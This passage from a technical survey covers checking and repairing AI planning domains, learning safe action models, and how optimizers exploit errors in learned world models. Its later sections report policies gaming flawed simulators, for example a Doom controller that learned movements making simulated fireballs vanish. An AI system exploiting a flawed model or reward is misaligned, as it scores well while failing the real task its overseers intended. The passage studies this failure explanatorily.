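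The user still has to think of the right property. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) use language models for this step. The models translate a plan written in ordinary language, and its expected behaviour, into a form that a model checker can compare. On a simplified set of plan-checking problems, GPT-5 achieved an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. The method checks individual plans rather than domains, and if a language model leaves the same constraint out of both translations, the check will not catch the omission.

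### Counterexamples that no planner would return

In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) object to how researchers had used model checkers on domains. In the buffer example, the planner's goal was to schedule five data-producing activities. Spin's counterexample contained only four, so no correctly working planner would have returned it as a plan. Shrinah and Eder worry that a designer who acts on such a counterexample will tighten the domain unnecessarily, which could block useful plans or introduce new errors.

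A microwave oven example illustrates the problem. Starting the oven with the door open puts it into an error state, so a model checker testing whether errors can occur returns the single action "start oven" as a counterexample. But a planner whose goal is to heat food would close the door before starting the oven. In this model, no plan that heats the food includes starting the oven with the door open.

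The objection is right about which plans a planner will return, but a counterexample that isn't a plan can still point to a fault in the domain. If the real system can't consume data from an empty buffer, Spin's sequence shows that the domain is missing a precondition, and that omission could cause a plan for another goal to fail.

#### Adding the goal to the property

Shrinah and Eder's solution is to search only for violations on the way to the goal. Let p be the condition that should always hold and g the goal. In the notation of temporal logic, F means "at some point". The model checker tries to confirm

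p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g),

which means that no sequence both violates p at some point and reaches g at some point. They also change the model so that no action is possible once g is true. Otherwise the model checker could reach the goal first and then add a pointless violation.

If the search finds a counterexample, the domain allows an unsafe plan for that goal. If an exhaustive search finds none, every plan that stops on reaching the goal satisfies p. In the flawed ball-carrying domain, a person could expose plans like the five-action one by writing the missing constraint as a property to check, such as "the robot never holds two balls".

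They tested the method on a planning-competition domain about cave diving. A diver uses one tank of oxygen for each swim and each photograph, and can surface only at the entrance. The goal is to photograph the first cave location and return to the surface. The safety property is that the diver never ends up away from the entrance with no full tank in hand or nearby.

Without a goal, the tools found a case in which a diver takes one tank, swims to the location and is stranded there. When the goal included only the photograph, they found a case in which the diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the picture and can't get back. With the full goal but without the rule that actions stop when the goal is reached, Spin found a case in which the diver completes the mission safely with four tanks, then goes back in and runs out of oxygen. With the complete method, neither Spin nor the planner found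 any violation.

The second result shows how much the guarantee depends on the goal. If a user asks only for a photograph, a plan that strands the diver is valid. Shrinah and Eder regard that request as illegitimate because every goal in the domain includes returning to the surface. But the domain's actions allow the diver to swim in without enough oxygen to return, so the guarantee doesn't protect a user who forgets to include the return in the goal.

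#### The cost of checking one problem at a time

The method covers one initial state and one goal. Shrinah and Eder point out that earlier methods also needed a fixed initial state and a fixed set of objects, so the goal is the only new restriction. They suggest repeating the check for each goal when an application has only a few. For a mission like Deep Space 1, where the goals changed at the last minute, engineers would have had to run the check again.

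They also counted the states each kind of search examined in artificial models. When a violation lay on the way to the goal, their method examined more states than an ordinary check because it had to continue from the violation to the goal. When there was no violation, Spin examined fewer states with their method because it could stop at the goal. The planner examined more states with their method once the goal was over three steps deep, because the added property complicated its model.

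Shrinah and Eder limit their claims to planners that never include unnecessary actions. Stopping at the goal prevents unnecessary actions after it, but a counterexample can still include them before it. Such a counterexample is a useful warning when using a satisficing planner, which might return that kind of plan.

### How well tools detect flawed domains

Some tools look for signs of error in the domain itself, without asking the user for a property or a goal. In *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, Sleath and Bercher (2023) tested well-known planners and editors on a collection of 56 domains with known mistakes. They found that no tool caught every error and none was strictly better than another, so a domain author can catch more errors by running several.

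The collection separates syntax errors from errors of meaning. Syntax errors include undefined names and facts with the wrong number of arguments, which some parsers accept. Linköping University similarly warns its students that VAL's parser doesn't notice a missing space between a dash and a type name. Errors of meaning include preconditions that can never be true, facts that no action changes, and effects that never make a difference. These are only warning signs, and the domain's author has to decide whether something is wrong.

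Such signs can reveal a missing constraint indirectly. For instance, if pick-up never fills the robot's hand, put-down's effect of emptying it never changes anything. But if put-down doesn't require the robot to be holding the ball, none of these signs appears, even though the domain permits an impossible action.

The test results also date from 2023. Sleath and Bercher (2023) warn in *Experimental Results for the PRICAI 2023 Paper "Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes"* that later versions of the tools may detect errors that the tested versions missed.

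#### Asking language models to find the error

Language models can compare a domain with a task description and with general knowledge about the world, so they may notice a constraint that is missing from the file. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a language model read task descriptions alongside generated domains and judged whether each domain contained semantic errors. Its instructions gave missing preconditions as an example. It was right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing, and found only 45% of the faulty domains.

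In *ALPSBench*, a benchmark for a 2026 planning conference, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues compared nine language models on a more detailed test. They wrote new domains so that the models could not rely on having seen them in training, then added or removed facts in the preconditions and effects of some actions. They asked each model whether an action contained a particular kind of error. Without worked examples, the models averaged 83.0% on questions about added facts and 70.5% on questions about missing ones. Two worked examples narrowed the gap, with averages of 83.7% and 75.0%.

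The models also raised many false alarms. On the yes-or-no questions without worked examples, they reported errors in 189 of 648 correct cases and missed 50 of 432 real errors. In a harder version, a model got no hint about the kind of error and had to decide whether an action was faulty, then name the exact fact responsible. The best model, o4-mini, got 30 of 40 such questions completely right. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

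In the same benchmark, the models had to write domains from descriptions. To check each one, Tantakoun and colleagues generated plans from the model's domain and from a trusted domain, then used VAL to test each plan in the other domain. If the plan from the trusted domain worked in the model's domain but the plan from the model's domain failed in the trusted one, they classified the model's domain as too permissive.

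Among the hardest domains, this was the most common mismatch across the models. Many of the generated domains produced plans, often because their actions lacked preconditions. In the easy and medium groups, the best combination of model and method produced domains that matched the trusted version in 5 of 16 cases, based on up to 100 plans for each of two problems per domain.

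## Repairing flawed domains and planning with incomplete ones

The author of a domain may know that it is too permissive but not which line to change. Programmers track down bugs with test cases, and a domain author can do the same with example plans. Someone still has to judge whether each plan would work in reality, but that is often easier than noticing what is missing from an action's definition.

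### Repair from plans that should work

In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (2023), Lin, Grastien and Bercher presented a program that starts from positive plans, which are plans that work in reality. If a positive plan is invalid in the domain, the program finds the smallest set of changes to the domain that makes the plan valid. It took less than a second on every flawed domain in their test set except one.

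The smallest repair may still be the wrong one. Take the ball domain in which put-down never frees the hand. The correct seven-action plan for two balls stops at its fifth action, the second pick-up, and any one of these five changes makes it valid:

- pick-up no longer requires hand-empty
- pick-up no longer makes hand-empty false
- pick-up makes hand-empty true
- move makes hand-empty true
- put-down makes hand-empty true

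Only the last change is right. Each of the others lets the robot hold two balls at once, so accepting one would turn a domain in which the planner finds no plan into one in which it can return impossible plans. In the 2023 paper, the domain's author decides which repair to accept, and can reject an implausible one and run the program again.

In its basic form, the program can only remove preconditions, remove delete effects or introduce add effects. These changes loosen a domain, so they can make it accept a plan it wrongly rejected. But when all preconditions are positive, loosening a domain never makes a valid plan invalid, so it can't remove a shortcut.

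### Adding plans that should fail

In 2025, Lin and colleagues added negative plans so that the program could repair permissive domains. Each one comes with the position of the first action that should be inapplicable. In robotics, a simulator or motion planner can supply that position. The program may now add or remove any precondition or effect, and it searches for the fewest changes that make every positive plan valid and every negative plan fail at the stated action.

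The search works as follows:

1. Start with no changes and check all the plans.
2. For each plan that behaves wrongly, list changes of which at least one is necessary. This list is a conflict.
3. Choose the smallest set of changes that includes at least one from every conflict found so far. Mathematicians call this a minimum hitting set.
4. Apply those changes to the original domain and check the plans again. If one still behaves wrongly, add the new conflicts and return to step 3.

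Every working repair must include a change from each conflict. When the search stops, no smaller repair exists, because any smaller set of changes would miss at least one conflict. Some conflicts are conditional, which means that if a repair includes one change, it must also include another from a list.

Now take the ball domain in which pick-up fails to make hand-empty false, and give the program these two plans:

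```
Negative plan, must fail at action 2:
  pick-up b1, pick-up b2, move A B, put-down b1, put-down b2

Positive plan, must work:
  pick-up b1, move A B, put-down b1
```

With only the negative plan, the first conflict contains several changes that would block the second pick-up. One requires the robot to already be holding the ball before it can pick it up. This would also block the first pick-up, and no earlier action could meet the requirement, so the program discards the change.

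Either of two changes to the pick-up action solves the problem. The correct one makes hand-empty false. The other makes the robot's location false, so after picking up a ball the robot is in no room and can't pick up another. Each repair is a single change, and the program has no basis for choosing between them.

The positive plan rules out the repair in which pick-up deletes the robot's location, because the robot then couldn't move to B, as move requires it to be somewhere first. This leaves only the correct repair. The positive plan would have been useless by itself, since the flawed domain already accepts it.

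Other flaws take more examples to repair. Suppose put-down doesn't require the robot to be holding the ball. The negative plan is to walk to B and put down ball 1, which fails at the second action, and the positive plan is the same as before. Both plans fit a repair that requires the robot to hold the ball, but they also fit one that requires only that its hand not be empty. The second repair would let a robot carrying ball 1 "put down" ball 2. To rule out that repair, the author needs another negative plan in which the robot tries to do this.

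#### How hard the search is

Lin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a repair with at most k changes exists is NP-complete when the actions name specific objects instead of using variables. A computer can check a proposed repair quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The result holds even if all the plans are negative.

Their proof uses a domain with a single action that has no preconditions. The action must fail in several starting states, each of which lacks certain facts. A repair can block the action only by adding preconditions, and these must include at least one fact missing from each state. Choosing the fewest preconditions is therefore the hitting-set problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. When actions have variables, the repair problem is at least as hard.

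#### How many errors the program repaired

For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues damaged 15 benchmark domains. In each domain, they loosened a random 20% of the actions by adding one error to each, then made another random 20% too strict. They generated positive and negative plans by comparing each damaged domain with the original. They then ran the new method and the 2023 method five times each, giving the 2023 method only the positive plans.

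Averaged over the 15 domains, the share of errors repaired rose from 26% with positive plans alone to 44% with both kinds of plan. It rose in 14 domains and stayed the same in the other. The share of proposed changes that corrected a real error changed little, from 70% to 67%. Lin and colleagues say this second share was higher with both kinds of plan in more than half the domains, but their table shows it higher in five, equal in three and lower in seven. They attribute the lower figures to the program's random choice among repairs of equal size.

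More than half of the errors remained. The program changes only what the plans require, so an error that no plan depends on stays in the domain. The number of plans did not predict success well. With eight plans, the program repaired every error in Sokoban, but with 17 it repaired only 16% of the errors in Thoughtful. Most repairs took less than 100 seconds, and many took less than 10.

The researchers also built three flawed domains by hand to imitate problems in robotics. The table gives the share of proposed changes that were correct, then the share of errors repaired:

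| Flaw | Positive plans only | Both kinds of plan |
|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld: the robot can take or stack blocks without checking that they are clear | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| BlocksWorld: unstack doesn't require an empty hand, and stack doesn't empty it | 60%, 30% | 100%, 100% |
| Gripper: pick doesn't require a free gripper, and drop doesn't free it | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

In the first and third domains, every plan that works in reality is also valid in the flawed domain, so the program finds nothing to repair from positive plans. The Gripper flaw includes an over-strict error, but this stays hidden because the pick action no longer checks the gripper. In the second BlocksWorld domain, picking a block up from the table still requires an empty hand, so some positive plans fail after a stack action. These failures reveal part of the problem.

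These results depend on having suitable negative plans. The researchers could compute them because they had the correct domain. Someone writing a new domain has to collect them from failed executions, simulations or careful readers.

### Domains written by language models

A language model can draft a domain from a plain-language description and revise it when told what is wrong. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (May 2023) used GPT-4 to write 41 actions for three domains. People who knew PDDL found 59 errors, 53 of them in a household domain. Only three were syntax errors. In one case, GPT-4 let the robot pick up an object from a piece of furniture without checking that nothing was stacked on top of it, much like the first BlocksWorld flaw above.

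The reviewers explained the 56 factual errors in plain English, and GPT-4 corrected them all after 59 messages. An ordinary planner using the corrected domains then solved all of the logistics tasks and 95% of the household tasks, failing on the rest because their goals had been mistranslated. GPT-4 planning on its own solved none of the logistics tasks and 15% of the household tasks. The reviewers were experts who read every action, so the results are weak evidence for how well this works on domains reviewed less closely.

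*Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automates more of the checking. The program looks for inconsistencies in a domain written by GPT-4, sends them back for correction and finally runs a planner. If the plan uses every action, the program accepts the domain as valid for that problem. The flawed ball domain would pass, because the impossible five-action plan uses all three actions. The check could catch a missing precondition in put-down, since the shortest plan would then never pick anything up. Smirnov and colleagues say their checks can't guarantee a correct domain and leave a final review to people.

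#### Feedback from valid plans

*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* replaces the human reviewer with the replay test described earlier, using up to two valid plans for each of five problems. When a plan fails, the language model receives a message about the failure and rewrites the domain. One version of the system chooses a message at random each time. Another tries several messages, keeps the resulting domains in a search tree and continues from the most promising one. It judges a domain largely by how few of the valid plans fail in it.

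This kind of feedback can't expose a domain whose only errors are missing preconditions and delete effects, because every valid plan passes, as proved earlier. If the domain also has lines that are too strict, a valid plan may fail because of one of them, and the model may happen to fix a permissive line while rewriting. It could also make the plan pass by loosening the wrong line, as in the five repairs to the ball domain.

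The paper also tests feedback based on landmarks. A landmark here is a set of actions from which every valid plan for a problem includes at least one. The system generates plans from the new domain and checks whether they contain the landmarks of the trusted one. In the two-ball problem, every valid plan includes the trip back from B to A, and the impossible five-action plan doesn't, so checking for that trip can expose the fault. But a landmark doesn't specify how often an action must occur. With four balls, a plan that carries two at a time includes one return trip and would pass.

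To score the results, the researchers sampled up to 100 plans per problem from each domain and checked them in the other. The score is

½ (share of trusted plans valid in the generated domain + share of generated plans valid in the trusted domain).

A domain that accepts every trusted plan but produces only impossible ones therefore scores 50%. On a checkers domain, gpt-5-nano with both kinds of feedback and search averaged 50%, with almost no variation over 20 runs. Domains that each scored 100% in one direction and 0% in the other would produce this result, but the paper doesn't report the two directions separately.

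Each combination of model and method had 160 runs, 20 for each of eight domains. The table gives the number of runs that scored 100%:

| Feedback | deepseek-chat | gpt-5-nano | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 30 | 17 |
| Valid plans, random message | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Valid plans, search | 17 | 46 | 28 |
| Landmarks, random message | 22 | 42 | 35 |
| Landmarks, search | 20 | 42 | 27 |
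| Both, random message | 11 | 37 | 32 |
| Both, search | 18 | 43 | 34 |

Feedback usually helped, but even the best combination reached a perfect score in only 46 of 160 runs. With gpt-5-mini, both kinds of feedback, and search, every domain had at least one perfect run, but a user without a trusted domain couldn't tell which runs were perfect.

As the paper describes it, search with landmarks ends once all the valid plans pass, even if the domain's own plans still lack a landmark. A domain that is too permissive can therefore end the search early. This may be one reason gpt-5-mini did better with randomly chosen landmark messages than with search, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

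### Planning when some lines are in doubt

Sometimes an author can't correct a domain but knows which parts are uncertain. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the author mark possible preconditions and possible effects, each with a probability of being real. With K such marks there are 2ᴷ complete domains, called completions, and the author assumes that one of them is correct. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

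R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every completion Dᵢ in which π succeeds.

Suppose the author of the ball domain isn't sure whether pick-up fills the robot's hand and gives each possibility a probability of ½. The five-action plan succeeds in one of the two completions, so its robustness is 0.5, while the seven-action plan succeeds in both and has a robustness of 1. A planner that looks for the most robust plan will choose the seven-action one, which includes the extra trip.

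A larger example from the paper has two actions and three uncertain lines, so it has eight completions. The first action may need a fact that is false at the start. If it does, the plan works only if the second action achieves the goal by itself. The plan fails in two of the eight completions, so its robustness is ¾ if all eight are equally likely. If the domain's author puts the probability that the first action needs the fact at 0.9, robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

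An uncertain line in a domain model differs from an action with random results because trying again won't help if, for example, a gripper can't lift heavy balls. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat a blocked action as having no effect and let the plan continue, so that a later action may achieve the same thing another way.

#### What robustness costs

In one experiment, robots load heavy containers onto trucks. For each manufacturer, there is a 0.7 probability that none of its robots can do this. A plan that tries robots from k manufacturers has a robustness of 1 − 0.7ᵏ. With one manufacturer, robustness is at most 0.3, so no plan is acceptable if the user requires 0.4. The maximum rises to 0.51 with two manufacturers and about 0.83 with five.

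With five manufacturers, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the plan's length from 48 actions to 66 and the planning time from about four minutes to nine. The planner used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough. In another experiment, on satellite photography, it failed to find a plan with a robustness of at least 0.7 within 15 minutes, even though one with 0.7075 existed.

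*Planning in Incomplete Domains* (Robertson, 2012) describes a printer component that may jam after handling a sheet of A4 paper and can't handle another sheet while jammed. A planner that accepts no risk assumes that every possible jam will occur, so it will probably find no plan. If it ignores the possibility, it may send every sheet through the same component. Robertson's planner, DeFAULT, assumes that the jam won't happen but keeps track of what would fail if it did. It then prefers plans that fail under fewer interpretations of the domain.

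Later planners also learn from past experience. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) presents PISA, a planner that uses robustness to guide its search, and an extension that uses earlier successful plans to make new ones more robust.

These methods protect only against errors the domain's author suspects. Someone who forgot the limit on the robot's hand wouldn't have marked it as uncertain, so the five-action plan would get a robustness of 1. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) tries to cover such omissions. Its method uses an incomplete domain and example runs from human users to build a set of possible domains that explain the examples, then looks for the plan most likely to work across them. The researchers tested it by removing features from complete domains.

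### Allowing only what the data prove

A safer approach is to leave out every action whose success the data don't guarantee. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, do this without a hand-written domain. Their method uses records of successful runs, including the full state before and after each action. For every action a, it learns

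- preconditions: everything that was true before every recorded use of a
- effects: every change that occurred in at least one recorded use of a.

These preconditions may include irrelevant facts, but they can't omit a real one, because a real precondition must have been true every time the action succeeded. The method can also miss an effect without predicting the wrong state. Suppose an action always switches a light on, but the light was already on in every record. The method doesn't learn the effect, but it learns that the light must be on beforehand, so it still correctly predicts that the light will be on afterward. Stern and Juba prove that any plan valid in the learned model works in the real domain.

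Stern and Juba's method learns both the precondition and the delete effect from one-handed runs in which the hand is always empty before a pick-up and full afterwards. It therefore never produces the five-action plan, even though it learns only from valid plans. The repair program couldn't find the missing constraint from valid plans because it keeps whatever the domain allows until a plan contradicts it, whereas Stern and Juba's method starts by allowing nothing.

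The guarantee assumes that the recorded facts can express the real preconditions. Suppose the records include each ball's position but nothing about the hand. If the robot picked up ball 2 once while ball 1 was in A and once while it was in B, the method treats ball 1's position as irrelevant. It will then let the robot pick up ball 2 while holding ball 1. The real rule, "ball 1 is not in the hand", isn't one of the simple facts the method can learn as a precondition, so the proof doesn't apply.

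#### Problems that safe models can't solve

Safety leaves many solvable problems without a plan in the learned model. In Stern and Juba's example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads it. After this single run, the learned action for driving from B to C requires the package to be on the truck. The planner can't send an empty truck along that road, and it has no action for picking up a package at A. Further runs under different conditions let the learner remove the unnecessary preconditions.

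Stern and Juba also calculate how many runs are enough. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables and d the largest number of values a variable can take. If new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones, then with probability 1 − δ the planner fails on at most a fraction ε of them after

m ≥ (2 ln d)(|A|/ε)(|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

runs. They consider this growth modest, since it is linear in the number of variables and nearly linear in the number of actions. The guaranteed figure is still large for small domains. The truck example has two variables with up to four values and 12 actions, not counting trips from a place to itself. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,600 runs. This is a worst-case bound, and a handful of well-chosen runs would teach the planner the whole domain. A problem unlike the recorded ones may remain unsolved however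 many runs there are, but any plan the planner does return will be safe. Researchers use a similar pessimism with learned dynamics models, where such firm guarantees are harder to obtain.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) pairs safe models with optimistic ones, which it calls complete. A complete model has a plan for every task that can be solved in the real domain, but its plans may fail. If the safe model has a plan, the user can carry it out. If the complete model has none, the task is impossible. When only the complete model has a plan, there isn't enough data to tell whether the task is possible.

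Complete models can also learn from failures. Suppose the robot is standing next to ball 2 while holding ball 1, and it tries and fails to pick up ball 2. If the successful runs have narrowed the possible preconditions of pick-up to an empty hand and the robot and the ball both being in the room, the empty hand was the only condition not met. It must therefore be a real precondition, and the complete model can add it after a single failure.

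## How optimizers find errors in learned dynamics models

A planner using Stern and Juba's safe model can choose only actions that the recorded runs support. But a neural network returns a prediction for any state and action, even a combination unlike anything in its training data, with no indication of how many examples support it.

### From a gap in the data to a bad plan

Suppose engineers want a robot to push a box as far along a table as it can with one push.

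1. An operator collects data with gentle pushes, using forces from 1 to 4 units. The box slides 10 cm for each unit of force.
2. The engineers fit a straight line, distance = 10 × force, which matches every recorded push.
3. The optimizer compares forces from 0 to 10, the full range of the motor.
4. The model has no data above 4, so it extends the line and predicts that a push of 10 will move the box 100 cm. The real box tips over at any force above 5 and doesn't slide at all.
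5. The optimizer chooses the push with the longest predicted distance, which is 10, and the robot knocks the box over.

Engineers usually check a model on recorded data kept out of training. That check would reveal nothing here, because the pushes in that data would be gentle too.

Now suppose a different model wrongly predicts that the box won't move at forces above 4. The optimizer chooses 4, and the box slides 40 cm, as predicted. A push of 5 would have moved it 50 cm, but the error goes unnoticed because the plan worked as expected. Both models are wrong about strong pushes, but the optimizer chooses one only when the error makes it look good. The same asymmetry exists between missing and unnecessary constraints in planning domains.

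Ha and Schmidhuber similarly argue that a policy usually exploits a learned model by visiting states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

### Why predictions about robots often lean towards success

Recordings of robots tend to show them succeeding, so a model trained on them may predict success where it should predict failure. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, the instruction described a robot grasping a milk carton and failing to lift it, but the video model generated a successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed.

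Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often this happens. They took successful runs from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks, and altered the actions, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran the altered sequences in the simulator to find out which ones failed. Then they had a publicly released world model rate each sequence, and counted a rating above 0.5 as a prediction of success:

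| LIBERO task group | Failing sequences rated as successes | Successful sequences rated as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| Spatial | 65.7% | 63.4% |
| Object | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 0.3% |

In all four groups, the model predicted success more often for the failing action sequences than for the successful ones. It couldn't reliably tell the two apart in any group, and a measure of how well its ratings separated them stayed between 0.46 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. In LIBERO-10, it predicted failure for nearly every sequence, so it wasn't always optimistic.

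Xu and colleagues suggest that errors can arise when the training data contain only one action for each situation, because a model can then match every recorded outcome without learning how a different action would change it. They didn't train a policy in this model, so their results show errors that an optimizer could exploit, but not that an optimizer did exploit them.

*DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates that world models predicted for four robot policies with the rates in a physics simulator. For the baseline predictions, the best-fitting line was

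predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087.

On that line, the predicted success rate is about 9% for a policy that never succeeds and almost exactly right for one that always succeeds. The excess came largely from videos that showed a completed task after a failed grasp, a kind of error that favours weak policies.

### How a small error grows over many steps

The box example needed only one prediction. In a longer plan, the model computes each predicted state from the one before it, so every error carries over into later predictions.

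Consider a pole that a motor keeps upright. Without the motor, its tilt grows by 20% at each step. The learned model is almost right, but each prediction is 0.1 degrees too low:

- real pole: next tilt = 1.2 × tilt
- model: next tilt = 1.2 × tilt − 0.1

If the pole starts half a degree from upright and the motor does nothing, the model predicts a next tilt of 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5 degrees. The simulated pole therefore never moves, while the real one falls:

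| Steps | Real tilt | Predicted tilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5° | 0.5° | 0° |
| 1 | 0.6° | 0.5° | 0.1° |
| 5 | 1.2° | 0.5° | 0.7° |
| 10 | 3.1° | 0.5° | 2.6° |
| 20 | 19.2° | 0.5° | 18.7° |

If there is a small penalty for using the motor, a planner will leave the motor off, because the model predicts that the pole will stay up without it.

In general, if each prediction adds an error ε and the system multiplies existing differences by a at each step, the error after H steps is

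ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᴴ⁻¹).

With a = 1.2, the sum grows without limit. If the tilt instead shrank by 20% at each step, a would be 0.8 and the error would never exceed 0.5 degrees. A one-step accuracy that is good enough for a stable system can therefore be useless for an unstable one.

Replanning helps because it replaces a predicted state with an observed one. After one real step, the robot measures a tilt of 0.6 degrees, and from there even the faulty model predicts that the pole will fall. The planner can then use the motor while the tilt is still small.

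*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two causes of growing error in video models of robots. One is feedback, in which the model builds on frames it generated itself. The other is that the policy changes during training, so its actions drift away from those in the model's training data and individual predictions get worse.

They tested their video model on recorded runs held out of training and scored how different the generated images looked from the real ones. The score rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512. The test used recorded actions, so it captured the effect of feedback but not of a changing policy. The score also measured only appearance, and images that look nearly the same can differ in whether the gripper is holding the object.

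### What different optimizers need to reach an error

An optimizer can exploit only the errors it reaches, and this depends on how it uses the model.

#### Sampling action sequences

Some planners generate many action sequences, predict the result of each and keep the best. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system, called visual foresight. Its video model learns from the robot's own unsupervised practice. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as an apple on a plate, and the robot looks for actions whose predicted video ends close to that picture. Ibarz and colleagues report that the planner could exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function, which made the robot's performance inconsistent.

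Sampling only requires the model to make predictions that the planner can score. The planner can exploit an error only if at least one sampled sequence runs into it, which may be easier than finding a legitimate plan. *RENEW* illustrates model exploitation with a maze in which a faulty model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. Suppose there are four possible moves at each step and only one sequence of moves follows each route. Random sampling will then find the false route about once in 64 attempts and the real one about once in 16,384.

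#### Following the gradient

An optimizer can also start from one action sequence and calculate how a small change to each action would affect the predicted return. It then adjusts all the actions in the direction that raises the predicted return, and repeats. *Dream-MPC* uses this method. It requires a differentiable model and reward, which neural networks provide.

This optimizer can reach an error only if the predicted return rises along the way from the starting plan. It may miss the hole in the maze wall if small changes to the route don't increase the predicted return. But because it adjusts every action at once, it can reach errors that depend on a precise combination of actions, which random sampling would almost never hit.

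The gradient can also be wrong where the predictions are accurate, because engineers usually train a model to match outcomes, not slopes. Suppose the predicted return differs from the true return by 0.01 sin(100x), where x is the size of an action. The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 1, which can send the search in the wrong direction.

*Dream-MPC* reports small gaps between predicted and actual return in 30 test runs on a single task. It says the likely reasons are that the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Gradient search therefore doesn't always lead to large errors, at least under these conditions.

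#### Training a policy

Training changes a policy gradually over many simulated runs. The policy first reaches an error in the model through chance variation in its actions. If the error raises the simulated reward, training makes those actions more likely, so later runs reach the error more often. Because the policy acts from many different states, it gains most from errors that recur in many of them.

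Many training methods also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that errors in the simulated runs pass into both the policy and these values. If the model wrongly predicts a reward in one state, training raises the value of that state, then of the states that lead to it. The policy can then learn to head for that state from many steps away.

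### Cheating in a simulated Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber saw a policy learn to exploit an error in their learned model of the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about one minute), and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 runs exceeds 750.

In "World Models" (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a VizDoom game in which an agent acted at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the 64 numbers for the next frame and whether the agent would die. The controller, which chose the agent's actions, trained on the second network's predictions and never received a real frame during training.

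In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing during some runs. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Moving has no such effect in the real game. The simulator was only an approximation learned from images, and it did not even reproduce the number of monsters correctly.

The controller also received the prediction network's internal memory as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could link its movements directly to the simulator's hidden state, which made errors easier to exploit.

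#### The effect of randomness

The prediction network produces a mixture of several probability distributions for the next frame. For example, one distribution can represent a monster firing and another the same monster not firing. The simulator draws the next frame at random from this mixture, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the simulator almost always picks the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely outcomes more often.

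Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game. These are the average scores, with the standard deviation after each:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

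An agent that acts at random averages 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures learned nothing useful. Someone choosing by simulated score would have picked the controller trained at a temperature of 0.10, which scored lowest in the real game. The controller that scored highest there had the second-lowest simulated score, and the researchers could identify it only by running the controllers in the real game.

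The failure at 0.10 had a simpler cause than the fireball trick. Firing was never the most likely outcome, so the simulated monsters didn't fire, no matter what the agent did. Almost any behaviour earned a near-perfect score, so training didn't favour dodging. The fireball trick is a clearer case of exploitation because it required particular movements. The table doesn't show how much of each gap came from the trick.

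Higher temperatures make such tricks less reliable. Suppose a trick works only if the simulator responds in a certain way 20 times in a row. It succeeds 82% of the time if each response has a probability of 99%, but only about 1% of the time if that probability falls to 80%. Dodging suffers less because the agent can react to where the fireball goes. Since the controller's score is an average over random runs, training then favours dodging.

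Randomness also made the simulator harder than the real game. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. This explains how the controller trained at 1.15 could score higher in the real game than in simulation. At 1.30 the simulator was too difficult, and the real score dropped, although it varied less from run to run.

A higher temperature can't correct every error, because it makes rare predictions more common but can't add events that the model never learned to predict. If the recorded runs had contained no fireballs, the simulated monsters would have been harmless at any temperature.

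#### Earlier attempts to account for uncertainty

Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen had already used uncertainty to counter model errors in PILCO, which they presented in 2011. PILCO learns a Gaussian process, a kind of model that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. It then trains a controller on many trajectories sampled from this model, for tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Ha and Schmidhuber say that PILCO's uncertainty estimates reduce the problem then known as model bias but don't fully solve it. Gaussian processes are also hard to scale to long recordings with many variables, such as video.

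Neural networks can handle such data, but in 2018 Kurutach and colleagues still described policies that exploited the regions where their networks had too little training data.

### Robot policies trained inside video models

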